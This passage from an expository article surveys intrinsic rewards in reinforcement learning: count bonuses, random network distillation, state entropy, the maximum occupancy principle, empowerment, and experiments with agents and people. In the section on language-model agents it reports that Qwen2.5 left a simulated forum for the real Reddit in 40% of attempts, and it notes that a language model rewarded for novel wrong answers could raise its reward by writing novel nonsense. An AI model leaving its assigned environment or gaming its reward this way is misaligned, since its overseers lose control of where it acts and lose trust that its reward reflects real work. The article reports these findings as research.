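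In the original static room, this reward avoids the noisy TV problem. The predictor has to match the target's output for the current colour, and that output is not random. Once the predictor has learned the outputs for red and green, the reward is close to zero, even though the next colour is unpredictable. With the panel of lights, every pattern is a new input, so the reward falls only as far as the predictor can generalise from one random pattern to another.

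The predictor can also generalise too well. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as a serious drawback, because over time the predictor adapts so well that the reward disappears.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The standard test for these bonuses was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, and most published agents before 2016 scored close to zero. With pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to get through 15 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points.

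Burda and colleagues then compared random network distillation with two alternatives, one that gave no bonus and one that gave a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. The table gives average final scores in four games.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 0 |
| Error in predicting the next screen | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 0 |
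| Random network distillation | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | −3 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error ended up going back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway no model could predict which room the agent would be in next, just as no model can predict the next image on a noisy television.

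Agents rewarded only with the distillation bonus, and not with points, still found more than half of the rooms, and one found 21. They explored best when "game over" did not cut off their future bonuses. Otherwise, an agent has reason to avoid a risky jump towards a secret room, because if it died it would lose the bonuses for anything it might discover later.

The best run rewarded with both points and the novelty bonus visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500, but few runs finished the level. The last room is behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once, so the player must leave some easy doors shut and give up the points for opening them. The bonus was too small to make saving keys worthwhile.

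A later method, Go-Explore, separates search from learning. It first finds high-scoring sequences of play and then trains a policy to imitate them (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026, *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*). *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) uses methods based on Go-Explore with language-model agents in text adventure games. Unlike an Atari agent, a language model may have read a guide to the game, so such a test needs to check what the model already knows. When asked for routes between locations, the model was right less than a fifth of the time, mostly by guessing common commands.

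### Spreading time evenly over states

A designer can also reward variety in the agent's behaviour as a whole. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, looked for the policy with the greatest entropy of visited states:

$$H(d_\pi) = -\sum_s d_\pi(s)\log d_\pi(s)$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. The entropy is greatest when the agent divides its time equally. If each of the four rooms is one state, that means a quarter of the time in each, for an entropy of 2 bits. If every pattern on the panel is a state, the agent should spend practically all its time in the static room.

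Their algorithm builds up a mixture of policies. It estimates the fraction of time $d(s)$ that the current mixture spends in each state $s$, sets a temporary reward of roughly $-\log d(s)$, trains a new policy on that reward, and adds the new policy to the mixture with a small weight. Then it repeats these steps. If the mixture spends half its time in the lamp room and 1% in the new room, the temporary rewards are 1 bit and 6.6 bits.

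Repeatedly running policies to estimate these shares takes a lot of computation. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026) instead calculate the solution by repeated updates. Their method did about as well as earlier ones in grid worlds without randomness.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed that variety is the goal of behaviour and that food and other rewards are only means to it. Under their maximum occupancy principle, the value of a state is

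$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big]$$

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of each.

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0 and the agent chooses among its actions at random. Each step earns 1 bit in any room with two buttons and 2 bits in the hub, where the agent has four actions. If $\beta$ is 1, the static room also earns 2 bits, because its light adds 1 bit of randomness. The new room and the lamp room earn the same as each other in either case, since they work the same way. Past visits don't affect the reward, so it is a reward for variety rather than novelty.

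An agent that is dead or out of energy has no choices left, and its value is zero. A living agent therefore has a reason to survive, even without a reward for surviving. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a grid with food in four corners. Their agent visited every location unless the portions of food were small, and when its energy was low it went almost straight to the food. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source, and one that moved at random died before it had seen much of the grid.

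In another simulation, the agent was a mouse that could lure a cat around an obstacle to reach food. The mouse circled about equally often in each direction. A mouse rewarded only for being alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time.

When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made movement in one room of the grid random, agents with a positive $\beta$ were sometimes drawn to it. More far-sighted agents spent less time in the room because they could not reliably get food while there. A safer source of endless variety would be harder to resist. Moreno-Bote and colleagues give the example of a gambler who would never leave a giant roulette table with countless possible bets.

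### Deriving the rewards from invariance

Count bonuses and entropy rewards belong to one mathematical family, though they come from different arguments. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (Nedergaard and Morales, 2025) derives this family from requirements that a reward for information should meet.

The derivation begins with rewards that depend only on a state's probability. The first condition is that the reward stay the same when the agent and environment take another step. The probability must therefore be the occupancy $p(s)$, the long-run share of time spent in the state, because only that distribution stays unchanged from step to step. The second condition is that re-encoding the states without losing information leave the total reward unchanged, and that the total respond consistently when an encoding does lose information. The reward must then be a strictly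 concave function of $1/p$. It may keep rising as a state gets rarer, but its slope with respect to $1/p$ must fall.

Their last requirement concerns the trade-off with task reward. As the weight on exploration grows, the best occupancy should move from the most rewarding states to an even spread along a natural path, the equivalent of a straight line in a curved space. This leaves a family with one adjustable number, $\alpha$ (unrelated to the weight in the occupancy principle):

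$$I_\alpha(s) = \frac{4}{1-\alpha^2}\left[\left(\frac{1}{p(s)}\right)^{\frac{\alpha+1}{2}} - 1\right]$$

At $\alpha = 0$, this is $4(1/\sqrt{p} - 1)$, which has the form of the count bonus. As $\alpha$ approaches −1, it becomes $-\ln p$, the reward for state entropy. The count version favours rare states more strongly. Its reward for a state that takes up 1% of the agent's time is 9 times its reward for one that takes up 25%, compared with 3.3 times for the entropy version.

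Unlike the $\alpha = 0$ reward, an actual count bonus shrinks everywhere as counts grow with experience. The $\alpha = 0$ reward depends on shares of time, which always add up to 1, so it never disappears.

The result narrows the choice of formula but does not determine what counts as a state. Treating all patterns on the panel as one state discards information, so the invariance requirement allows the reward to change. The static room can therefore still score low or high, depending on how states are defined. Nedergaard and Morales leave the choice of representation to future research and say that experiments will be needed to determine which function works best.

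### Variety without information

An agent can maximise any of these rewards and still miss what it most needs to know. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this with a machine whose alarm may ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. Inspecting it reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but then switches off a display. Playing with it keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows.

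An agent that inspects could simulate the display itself. An agent that plays instead can never make up for skipping the inspection, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent. Yet when a count-based bonus is summed over 64 or more steps, every optimal policy skips the inspection.

The rewards for entropy and occupancy do badly in similar examples. In a world with three states, every policy that maximises state entropy goes to a random state that reveals nothing and stays there. In another world, with five states, the best policies under the maximum occupancy principle discover the unknown fact only a third of the time.

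Variety and information often go together, although Viteri and colleagues built these worlds to separate them. In the four rooms, a reward based on visit counts sends the agent to the new room, where it has the most to learn. But the examples support treating these rewards as diversive, because the agent is not looking for the answer to a question, and random digits earn it as much reward as a fact would.

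### Novelty bonuses for language models

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) surveys the bonuses researchers have used to make language models explore, including entropy, random network distillation and novelty scores based on a model's internal states. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for choosing words unpredictably, resembles the action term in the maximum occupancy principle.

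*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports one of the clearer gains from a novelty bonus. Only correct answers earn the bonus, and their novelty is the average surprise of their most surprising tokens, as measured by a frozen copy of a model. On a set of hard olympiad mathematics problems, the starting model solved 23.0% within 32 attempts. Ordinary training raised this to 29.0%, and the same training with the bonus raised it to 36.0%. In smaller pilots, an entropy bonus did as well but was less stable.

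Because the copy is frozen, an unusual answer still counts as novel after the model has given it a thousand times, whereas a bonus based on visit counts would shrink with each repetition.

Punjwani and Goldblum used random network distillation to compute a novelty bonus from a language model's internal states. A correct answer scored 1 plus the bonus and a wrong one scored −1, apart from a penalty for excessive length. When they gave the bonus to wrong answers too, training became unstable because the model could increase its reward by writing novel nonsense. *ExTra* (2026) also restricts its bonus to correct answers.

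Even with this restriction, adding the bonus directly to training made the model's answers more diverse, but it made the model slightly worse at mathematics and harmed its general knowledge. Punjwani and Goldblum explain that the reward measures only mathematics, so damage elsewhere doesn't lower it. They therefore trained a separate explorer with the bonus, kept at most 500 of its correct answers per round, and used these to train a student that never received the bonus. After one round, the student did better than a model given four times as many steps of ordinary training.

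As with the panel of lights, counting answers requires deciding which ones are the same. *CDE* describes an attempt to turn each chain of reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sort the lists into the cells of a grid, and count visits to each cell. The lists did not separate different patterns of reasoning well enough, so exploration was ineffective. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses a learned pseudo-count instead. It averages the pseudo-counts of the decisions along each solution and trains the model on the solutions with the lowest averages.

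### Boredom and the level of stimulation

In Berlyne's account, diversive exploration starts when there is too little stimulation and stops when there is enough. A novelty bonus has no such set point. Two agents with identical visit counts get the same bonus for entering the new room, even if one has just spent hours in the lamp room and the other has just left a room full of changing lights. A person would probably be more eager to enter the new room after hours in the lamp room.

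Novelty bonuses do fade, but for other reasons. A count bonus falls as visits accumulate, and Punjwani and Goldblum lowered the weight of theirs from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds on a fixed schedule. Neither bonus rises again. A person who has seen every room can still get bored after a month in one of them and want to see the others again, but an agent's visit counts never go down.

A reward based on shares of time resembles boredom more closely. The longer the agent stays in the lamp room, the larger that room's share of its time and the greater the reward for going elsewhere. But the agent never has enough variety. Moreno-Bote and colleagues build this into their theory, in which a drive such as thirst ends when the animal drinks, while the objective of varied behaviour is always active.

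Once the agents with random network distillation had collected all the points they knew how to get, they often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous situations are rewarding because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Rarity alone could thus explain behaviour that, in a person, might come from boredom and a search for excitement.

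Psychologists' optimal-arousal models do have a set point. Di Nocera, Finzi and colleagues (2014), in *The role of intrinsic motivations in attention allocation and shifting*, compare it to the way a body regulates itself. An invented reward shows how this could work in a machine:

$$r_t = -(A_t - A^*)^2, \qquad A_t = 0.9A_{t-1} + 0.1x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the stimulation at step $t$, $A_t$ is a running average of it, and $A^*$ is the preferred level. Suppose stimulation is measured as surprise and the preferred level is 0.5 bits. After a long stay in the lamp room, the agent's average is 0.014. If it moves to the static room, where each press produces 1 bit of surprise, the average rises toward the preferred level and passes it at the seventh press. More noise then moves the average further above that level, so the agent has a reason to return to the lamp room instead of staying with the noise.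 To stay near its preferred level, it would divide its presses about equally between the two rooms.

Di Nocera and colleagues tested a different model, which adapted Litman's wanting and liking for a simulated robot that had to find food and water and avoid danger. Liking became a reward for novelty, and wanting became the robot's remaining energy, so the robot had a stronger need to explore when it had more energy. The curious robot learned faster, behaved more safely and ended up with more energy than one without curiosity. Its curiosity depended on its present condition, as Berlyne's theory requires, but a robot with plenty of energy isn't necessarily bored.

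Boredom may depend on how much useful information is available, as well as on the level of stimulation. In three experiments, *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* found that people were more bored when there was little useful information, and that people who were more bored explored more. The paper presents this as a first step towards a formal model. If boredom does depend on useful information, the static room should become boring despite its constant variety, and a bored agent should leave it for the new room. An agent that only regulates its level of stimulation would have no reason to prefer the new room once it had learned how the buttons worked.

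## Empowerment as a reward for control

Empowerment depends on what an agent could do next and whether it would notice the different effects of its actions, whereas novelty bonuses depend on where it has been and information gain depends on what it has learned. Psychologists described a motive for control long before anyone wrote a formula for empowerment, but they did not treat that motive as a kind of curiosity.

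### Effectance and competence

In 1959 the psychologist Robert White revisited findings that drive theory could not explain, such as Harlow's monkeys working on puzzles. He noticed that exploring and playing usually involve having an effect on something. A baby shakes a rattle, hears it, and shakes it again. White called the motive behind this behavior "effectance" and the pleasure of satisfying it a "feeling of efficacy". He used "competence" for the ability to deal effectively with one's surroundings, which he thought humans acquire largely through this sort of play. He also thought that this motive subsides once someone has explored a situation so thoroughly that it offers no new possibilities.

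Edward Deci and Richard Ryan later named competence as one of three basic psychological needs, along with autonomy and relatedness (a sense of connection with other people). In their theory, feeling effective at an activity makes people more intrinsically motivated to do it, provided they also feel they are doing it by choice.

Empowerment is a numerical measure of control. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), which introduced it, begins with James Gibson's theory that animals perceive places in terms of what they can do there, and with the board game Othello, in which players do better if they keep many moves available. It sums up the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." The idea did not come from White, whom the paper never cites. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and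 Polani, 2014) adds some psychological precursors, including Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which suggests that people avoid situations where their actions have random effects or none, and that being stuck in such situations can harm their mental health.

### Control as the capacity of a channel

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv published in the same year, gives the formal definition, which treats acting as sending a message. The agent chooses a sequence of $n$ actions, and $n$ steps later it reads its sensors. It has control over what it senses if the reading reveals which sequence it chose, and none if the reading would have been the same whatever it did. The mutual information between the actions and the reading measures the degree of control.

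Mutual information also depends on how often the agent uses each sequence, so the definition takes the best case:

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\, S_{t+n} \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the agent's current state, $A^n$ is the sequence of actions, $S_{t+n}$ is the later sensor reading, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity.

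Empowerment is a maximum over the ways the agent could choose its actions, so it doesn't depend on how the agent does choose them. Someone in the lamp room who presses left nine times out of ten transmits 0.469 bits per press, and someone who always presses left transmits nothing. The room's empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, since either person could press the two buttons equally often.

Empowerment counts only effects that reach the agent's own sensors. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, the patient has no empowerment over that neuron.

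In a world without randomness, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about (Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi, *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*). On an endless grid where an agent can stay put or move one cell in four directions, it can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, in every cell.

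Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on this grid. A box that the agent can't move blocks some paths, and empowerment near it falls to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can choose among about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can't see the pushable box, empowerment is again 5.93 bits everywhere.

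A designer can use this dependence on sensors deliberately. Rasheed and colleagues calculate "object empowerment" by giving the agent a sensor that registers only one object, such as a can the agent has to move to a bin. A tool is useful if it increases the agent's empowerment over the can.

### Empowerment in the four rooms

For a single action, the four rooms score as follows:

| Room | Empowerment | Reason |
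|---|---|---|
| Lamp room | 1 bit | Two buttons reliably give two colours |
| New room | 1 bit | The box works in the same way |
| Static room | 0 bits | The colour is unrelated to the button |
| Hub | 2 bits | Four actions reliably open four doors |

The hub scores 2 bits only because its doors are reliable. Suppose instead that each action opens its own door with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. If the agent uses the four actions equally often, each door still opens a quarter of the time, and the entropy of the outcome is still 2 bits. But someone who knows which action the agent took is now left with an uncertainty of

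$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 1.36 \text{ bits}$$

Empowerment is the difference, about 0.64 bits. Four unreliable actions therefore give less control than the two reliable buttons in the lamp room.

Randomness raises surprise but lowers empowerment. An agent that knows how the static room works gets no reward there, so the noisy TV problem does not arise. The maximum occupancy principle can also reward randomness, but Moreno-Bote and colleagues point out that it approximates empowerment when it gives unpredictable results a negative weight.

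### The untried box

The new room's empowerment of 1 bit depends on how its box works, which an agent that has never pressed the buttons doesn't know. The agent has to calculate empowerment from its world model, which so far gives even odds of red and green for both buttons. Under that model, the colour would give no information about which button the agent had pressed, so the agent estimates 0 bits.

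The same model gives 0.92 bits for the lamp room, slightly below the true value because even after 100 presses of each button it assigns a small probability to the unexpected colour. An agent that maximises estimated empowerment has no reason to try the new box, because it can't distinguish that box from the static one and has already found places with higher estimates.

The agent could make a more careful calculation by averaging the empowerment over every way the box might work. If each button's chance of red is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other's, the average is about 0.15 bits. This puts the new room above the static room but far below the lamp room.

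*Active Inference* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. Before it has seen the cue, left and right look the same to it, so its three actions amount to two options. Visiting the cue is the only action with any expected information gain (1 bit), and afterwards every action leads to a distinct state. Information can thus increase the agent's perceived empowerment. The paper adds that gaining information also depends on empowerment, because an agent whose actions made no difference could not go and get information.

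One remedy is to use curiosity first. *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning* (Magrans de Abril and Kanai, 2018) trains a world model with a curious agent, then uses the model to calculate the rewards of a second agent that seeks empowerment.

Another approach is to reward the agent for improving its estimate of empowerment. *Exploration via Empowerment Gain* proposes this reward and presents it as a combination of novelty, surprise and learning progress. In simple grid worlds, an agent with this reward still tended to explore everywhere, but it concentrated on areas where it seemed to have more influence. It avoided traps and the more random areas.

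The new room shows why this might work. After the agent has pressed each button once, its predicted chances of red are 2/3 for left and 1/3 for right, and its estimate of empowerment rises from 0 to 0.08 bits. The estimate reaches 0.59 bits after ten presses of each button and 0.92 after 100. The agent gets a reward as the estimate rises and very little once it levels off. In the static room, the estimate stays close to 0. A random box that the agent had never tried would look slightly controllable after one press (0.02 bits), because a single result makes the two buttons seem different, but more presses would correct this.

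### Calculating empowerment in small worlds

When the agent has a world model and only a few possible actions and outcomes, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can find the maximum. It begins with any distribution that gives every action some probability, and repeats these steps:

1. Work out how likely each outcome is overall, given the present mix of actions.
2. For each action, calculate the divergence between the outcomes it leads to and the overall outcomes.
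3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 raised to the power of its divergence, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Actions with distinctive results become more frequent, and actions whose results look like the average become rarer. Suppose the lamp room's box had a third button that gave a random colour:

| Round | Left | Right | Random button | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
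| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.059 | 0.941 |

The probabilities approach one half, one half and zero, because the third button adds nothing to the agent's control, and the information approaches 1 bit. The problem is concave, so all peaks are equally high and the search can't get stuck at a false maximum.

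*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that calculating a state's empowerment requires no information about neighbouring states, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning value depends on the values of the states that follow. Once every state has an empowerment score, the agent can use the scores as rewards and plan a route to the highest-scoring states.

Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation. Moreno-Bote and colleagues explain that the mutual information between a long series of actions and its results is not the sum of the information in its parts, so an agent can't calculate a ten-step value by adding ten one-step values. On the open grid with five actions, there are about 9.8 million ten-step sequences, but they lead to only 221 different cells.

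In worlds without randomness, Salge and colleagues save time by trying only a sample of the possible action sequences and counting the distinct results. This makes the agent's decisions partly random, which helped in some of their simulations.

Magrans de Abril and Kanai skip part of the maximisation by assuming that the agent uses all its actions equally often when they estimate the range of possible outcomes. On the three-button box, the useless button would then lower the agent's score from 1 bit to 0.667 bits, as in the table's first row, without reducing its control. They acknowledge that the shortcut could matter most where some actions have more random results than others.

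### Estimating empowerment in large worlds

A robot with many joints, or a game with a detailed screen, has too many actions and outcomes for this algorithm. A common alternative trains a neural network, the decoder, to guess the agent's action from the result. For any decoder $q$,

$$I(A; S') \ge H(A) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(a \mid s')\right]$$

where $H(A)$ is the entropy of the agent's actions and $S'$ is the later state. The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound. In the lamp room, with both buttons used equally, $H(A)$ is 1 bit. A decoder that always gives the correct button a probability of 0.9 puts the bound at 1 + log₂ 0.9, or 0.85 bits. A decoder that has learned nothing and gives even odds puts it at 0.

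A low score can therefore mean either that the agent has little control or that the decoder is poor. The problem of the untried box recurs here, because the decoder has not been trained on results that the agent has never produced.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) say in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that earlier methods based on neural networks worked in simple settings but did not scale to large ones. Their method starts from skill discovery, which trains a single policy to behave in many different ways. The policy receives a code, called the skill, as an extra input. During training, a skill is drawn at random, the policy runs with it, and a classifier predicts the skill from the resulting states. The policy earns more reward when the classifier identifies the skill correctly, so it learns to reach different states with different skills. If a classifier could always identify which of eight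 equally likely skills was used, the agent would have at least 3 bits of control.

Skill discovery alone does not maximise empowerment. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the most control that any set of skills could give from a state, from effective empowerment, the control that a particular set gives. Skill discovery improves effective empowerment, usually from a fixed starting point, but doesn't lead the agent to seek out states with better options.

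Ji and colleagues trained two policies together. The first moves the agent to a new state, and the second carries out a randomly chosen skill from there. The first policy's reward is an estimate of the new state's potential empowerment, based on how well the skills can be told apart.

Using skills also changes what empowerment measures, because a skill can react to what happens, while the 2005 definition uses sequences of actions fixed in advance. On a slippery floor, a fixed sequence of steps might end almost anywhere, but a skill that corrects each slip could still reach a chosen spot, and the reactive version includes this ability as control.

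The behaviour depended on what the designers counted as an outcome. When they counted the position and joints of a simulated four-legged robot in a closed arena with a ball, the robot went to the middle and stayed there. When they counted only the ball's position, it went to the ball and learned to kick it in different directions. In Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, the agent reached seven or eight of the 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic reward. It fought or dodged zombies and, early in training, built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive did not learn the more complex crafting.

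In Crafter, Ji and colleagues counted only the contents of the agent's inventory. If health had counted, a skill for losing health would have added to the agent's options as much as one for gaining it. In the arena, when all 42 measurements of the robot and ball counted, an agent trained with the version of the formula closest to the theory scored highly by making tiny movements that the classifier could tell apart, without doing anything interesting. A less exact version worked better there, although the exact one worked better in Crafter. A high estimate of empowerment is therefore weak evidence of useful control unless one also looks at the behaviour.

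Another difficulty is that stored data record only what somebody did. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) compares its skill-based estimate with methods that measure the information carried by the actions taken. With recordings of the person who pressed left nine times out of ten, such methods would estimate empowerment in the lamp room at no more than 0.469 bits.

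### The empowerment of language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses empowerment to evaluate agents rather than to train them. The agents are language models that act over many steps, for example by browsing websites. Evaluators usually have to write a task and decide what counts as success. Empowerment requires neither, so it might be a general measure of ability.

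Their method estimates effective empowerment, which is how much information an agent's action gives about the state a random number of steps later. As with novelty bonuses, simple counting works badly for text, because different sentences can describe the same state. The method therefore uses learned representations of the text, and compares how well it can predict the future from the present text with and without the action. In a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the true values can be calculated, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

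Agents that did better at the tasks usually had higher empowerment. When agents were not told to reason step by step, their empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. Song and colleagues also compared four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Empowerment rose with task reward on three of the four sites (correlations of 0.83 to 0.94) but not on the shopping site, where the tasks also required reasoning about prices. For all four sites combined, the correlation was only 0.39.

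The exceptions arose because the measure rewards control over outcomes, even when that control doesn't help with the task. Qwen2.5 left the simulated forum for the real Reddit in 40% of its attempts. It failed the tasks, but its empowerment score was high because it reached many different pages. In a test of customer service for a shop, where every model succeeded less than a tenth of the time, smaller models invented invalid commands and got back many different error messages. Since the messages depended on the commands, this counted as control, and the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones.

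The score also can't exceed the entropy of the agent's actions, so an agent would score 0 in any situation where it always took the same action, even an excellent one. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals, which makes the actions vary, but the score then depends partly on the choice of goals, even though goals don't appear in the formula.

Empowerment may be more useful for finding important moments than for ranking models. In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones (the negative value is an approximation error, since true mutual information is never negative). A monitor could use such jumps to notice when an agent gains access to something, without a list of everything it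 should not access.

### The case against calling it curiosity

Curiosity about something ends, or at least weakens, when a person has found it out, but empowerment can stay at its maximum where nothing is left to learn. After 200 presses, there is almost nothing left to learn in the lamp room, but its empowerment is still 1 bit. The hub's is 2 bits on the first visit and the thousandth. In the new room, where there is most to learn, an estimate of empowerment can be at its minimum.

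As the theory predicts, the simulated robot went to the middle of the arena and stayed there. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an empowered agent could remain in a small area where it can switch between many states. Staying somewhere to keep options open may reflect a preference for freedom, but it doesn't show curiosity about where those options lead.

Salge and colleagues regard this independence from learning as an advantage, because empowerment gives an agent something to do even when there is nothing new to learn or experience. They distinguish rewards that depend on the agent's past from those that depend on its possible futures, and place empowerment in the second group. Magrans de Abril and Kanai distinguish curiosity from empowerment by the direction of information flow. Curiosity brings information from the environment to the agent, while empowerment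 concerns how much information the agent can send to the environment.

White's effectance is also closer to curiosity than empowerment is. Effectance subsides when a situation has no new possibilities, whereas empowerment counts old possibilities as well as new ones.

### Gopnik's case that seeking control is causal learning

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that seeking empowerment is a way to learn how the world works. She made this argument in *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain* (2024) and developed it with Yiu, Allen and colleagues in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025).

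The argument starts from a widely held philosophical account of causation, in which one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. People can therefore test for a cause by experiment, varying one thing and seeing whether another varies with it. That amounts to looking for high mutual information between actions and outcomes. Seeking empowerment should therefore lead an agent to discover causes, and learning the causes around it should make the agent more empowered.

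Yiu and colleagues illustrate empowerment with lights. An ordinary switch gives two outcomes, or 1 bit. A dimmer with eight settings gives 3 bits and reveals more about how the light can vary. A dial that set the brightness at random would give 0 bits, however much the light changed. An agent rewarded only for variety might favor the random dial, but someone trying to find out what the dial does would soon give up on it.

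Studies of infants suggest that control can be rewarding in itself. In the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier used a ribbon to connect a baby's foot to a mobile, so that kicking moved the mobile. Three-month-olds learned to kick and varied their kicks. In related studies, babies carried on with only a brief glance to check that the action still worked. They smiled and cooed when they caused the movement, but not when it happened without them. More recently, researchers observed babies alternating between kicking and keeping still, which reduces the movement they see but makes the effect of their kicking clearer.

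Yiu and colleagues also tested 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults with three imaginary machines that turned one star into another. One machine always produced the same size of star, one produced random sizes, and one produced a small, medium or large star depending on the slot used. By the formula, the third machine has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the other two have none. When asked to make an extra-small star, which none of the machines had yet produced, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the right slot on the third machine.

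This shows that people can recognise control and use it, but the task required them to. Asking which machine they would keep to play with is a better test of intrinsic preference. The controllable machine was chosen by 59% of the adults and 31% of the children, whose choices were spread about evenly over the three machines. Both groups were more drawn to the random machine for play than for work. If children explore in order to gain control, I would expect them to show a clearer preference for the controllable machine when they have nothing particular to make.

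Evidence from adults connects control more directly to learning. In *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Dai and Gopnik, 2025), about 40 people combined coloured objects for up to ten minutes to discover a hidden rule, then predicted the results of 12 new combinations. People tended to choose combinations that scored higher on empowerment, information gain and entropy, but only empowerment predicted who would do well on the test. An increase of one standard deviation in empowerment was associated with 41% higher odds of a correct answer.

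That result is weaker evidence for empowerment than it appears, because the "information gain" in this experiment was a score for trying combinations the person had seldom tried, which is closer to a novelty bonus. Adding all three measures together only marginally improved the prediction of test scores (p = 0.084). In a second experiment, with a machine that responded to certain features of an object, Dai and Gopnik calculated information gain from people's possible beliefs about the rule. This measure also predicted success, with 66% higher odds per standard deviation, compared with 110% for empowerment. People who had already worked out part of the rule may also have found it easier to choose actions that gave them control, so the learning could have come before the control.

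Gopnik's argument depends on what "empowerment" means. By the 2005 definition, the new room has 1 bit of empowerment whether or not anyone knows how its box works, so learning the rule doesn't increase the room's empowerment, only the control that the agent knows it has. Yiu and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning usually treats empowerment as a feature of environment states and leaves out the agent's internal model, though they think improving the model is by far the most effective way to gain control.

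Even known control can change independently of causal knowledge. Walking from the lamp room to the hub doubles the agent's empowerment without teaching it anything. Discovering that the static room is random improves its causal model without giving it any new control. Yiu and colleagues allow for the first case, since they say that people can gain empowerment either by learning how the world works, as in science, or by changing it, as when an engineer builds a car with a gas pedal. Only gaining empowerment by learning resembles curiosity.

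Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) redefine empowerment in *What Is Worth Representing?*. Their "representational empowerment" measures an agent's control over its own internal representations, and scores a concept by how much it would expand what the agent can later model and plan. People in their causal-learning task built models that helped them reach many goals, even when a more faithful model was possible. Representational empowerment predicted their choices better than information gain did.

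Empowerment gain and representational empowerment are better candidates for curiosity than the original measure, since an agent can earn them by learning. But they give more reward for knowledge that the agent can use to bring something about. People in Berlyne's experiment were curious about which author had written a quotation, even though they could do nothing with the answer.

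## Tests of the rewards on simulated agents and on people

Researchers can simulate an agent that pursues a particular reward and measure how well it explores. To find out whether people explore in a similar way, they record people's choices in a game and check which reward best predicts those choices.

### Six rewards in generated mazes

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, compared novelty, surprise, information gain, empowerment, the maximum occupancy principle and a sixth reward, for reaching states that are hard to get to from anywhere except the agent's present position. Their agents moved around mazes generated by a program. A typical maze had 100 states, of which 64 were in four rooms and the rest in corridors. The rooms could have special properties:

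| Room | Property |
|---|---|
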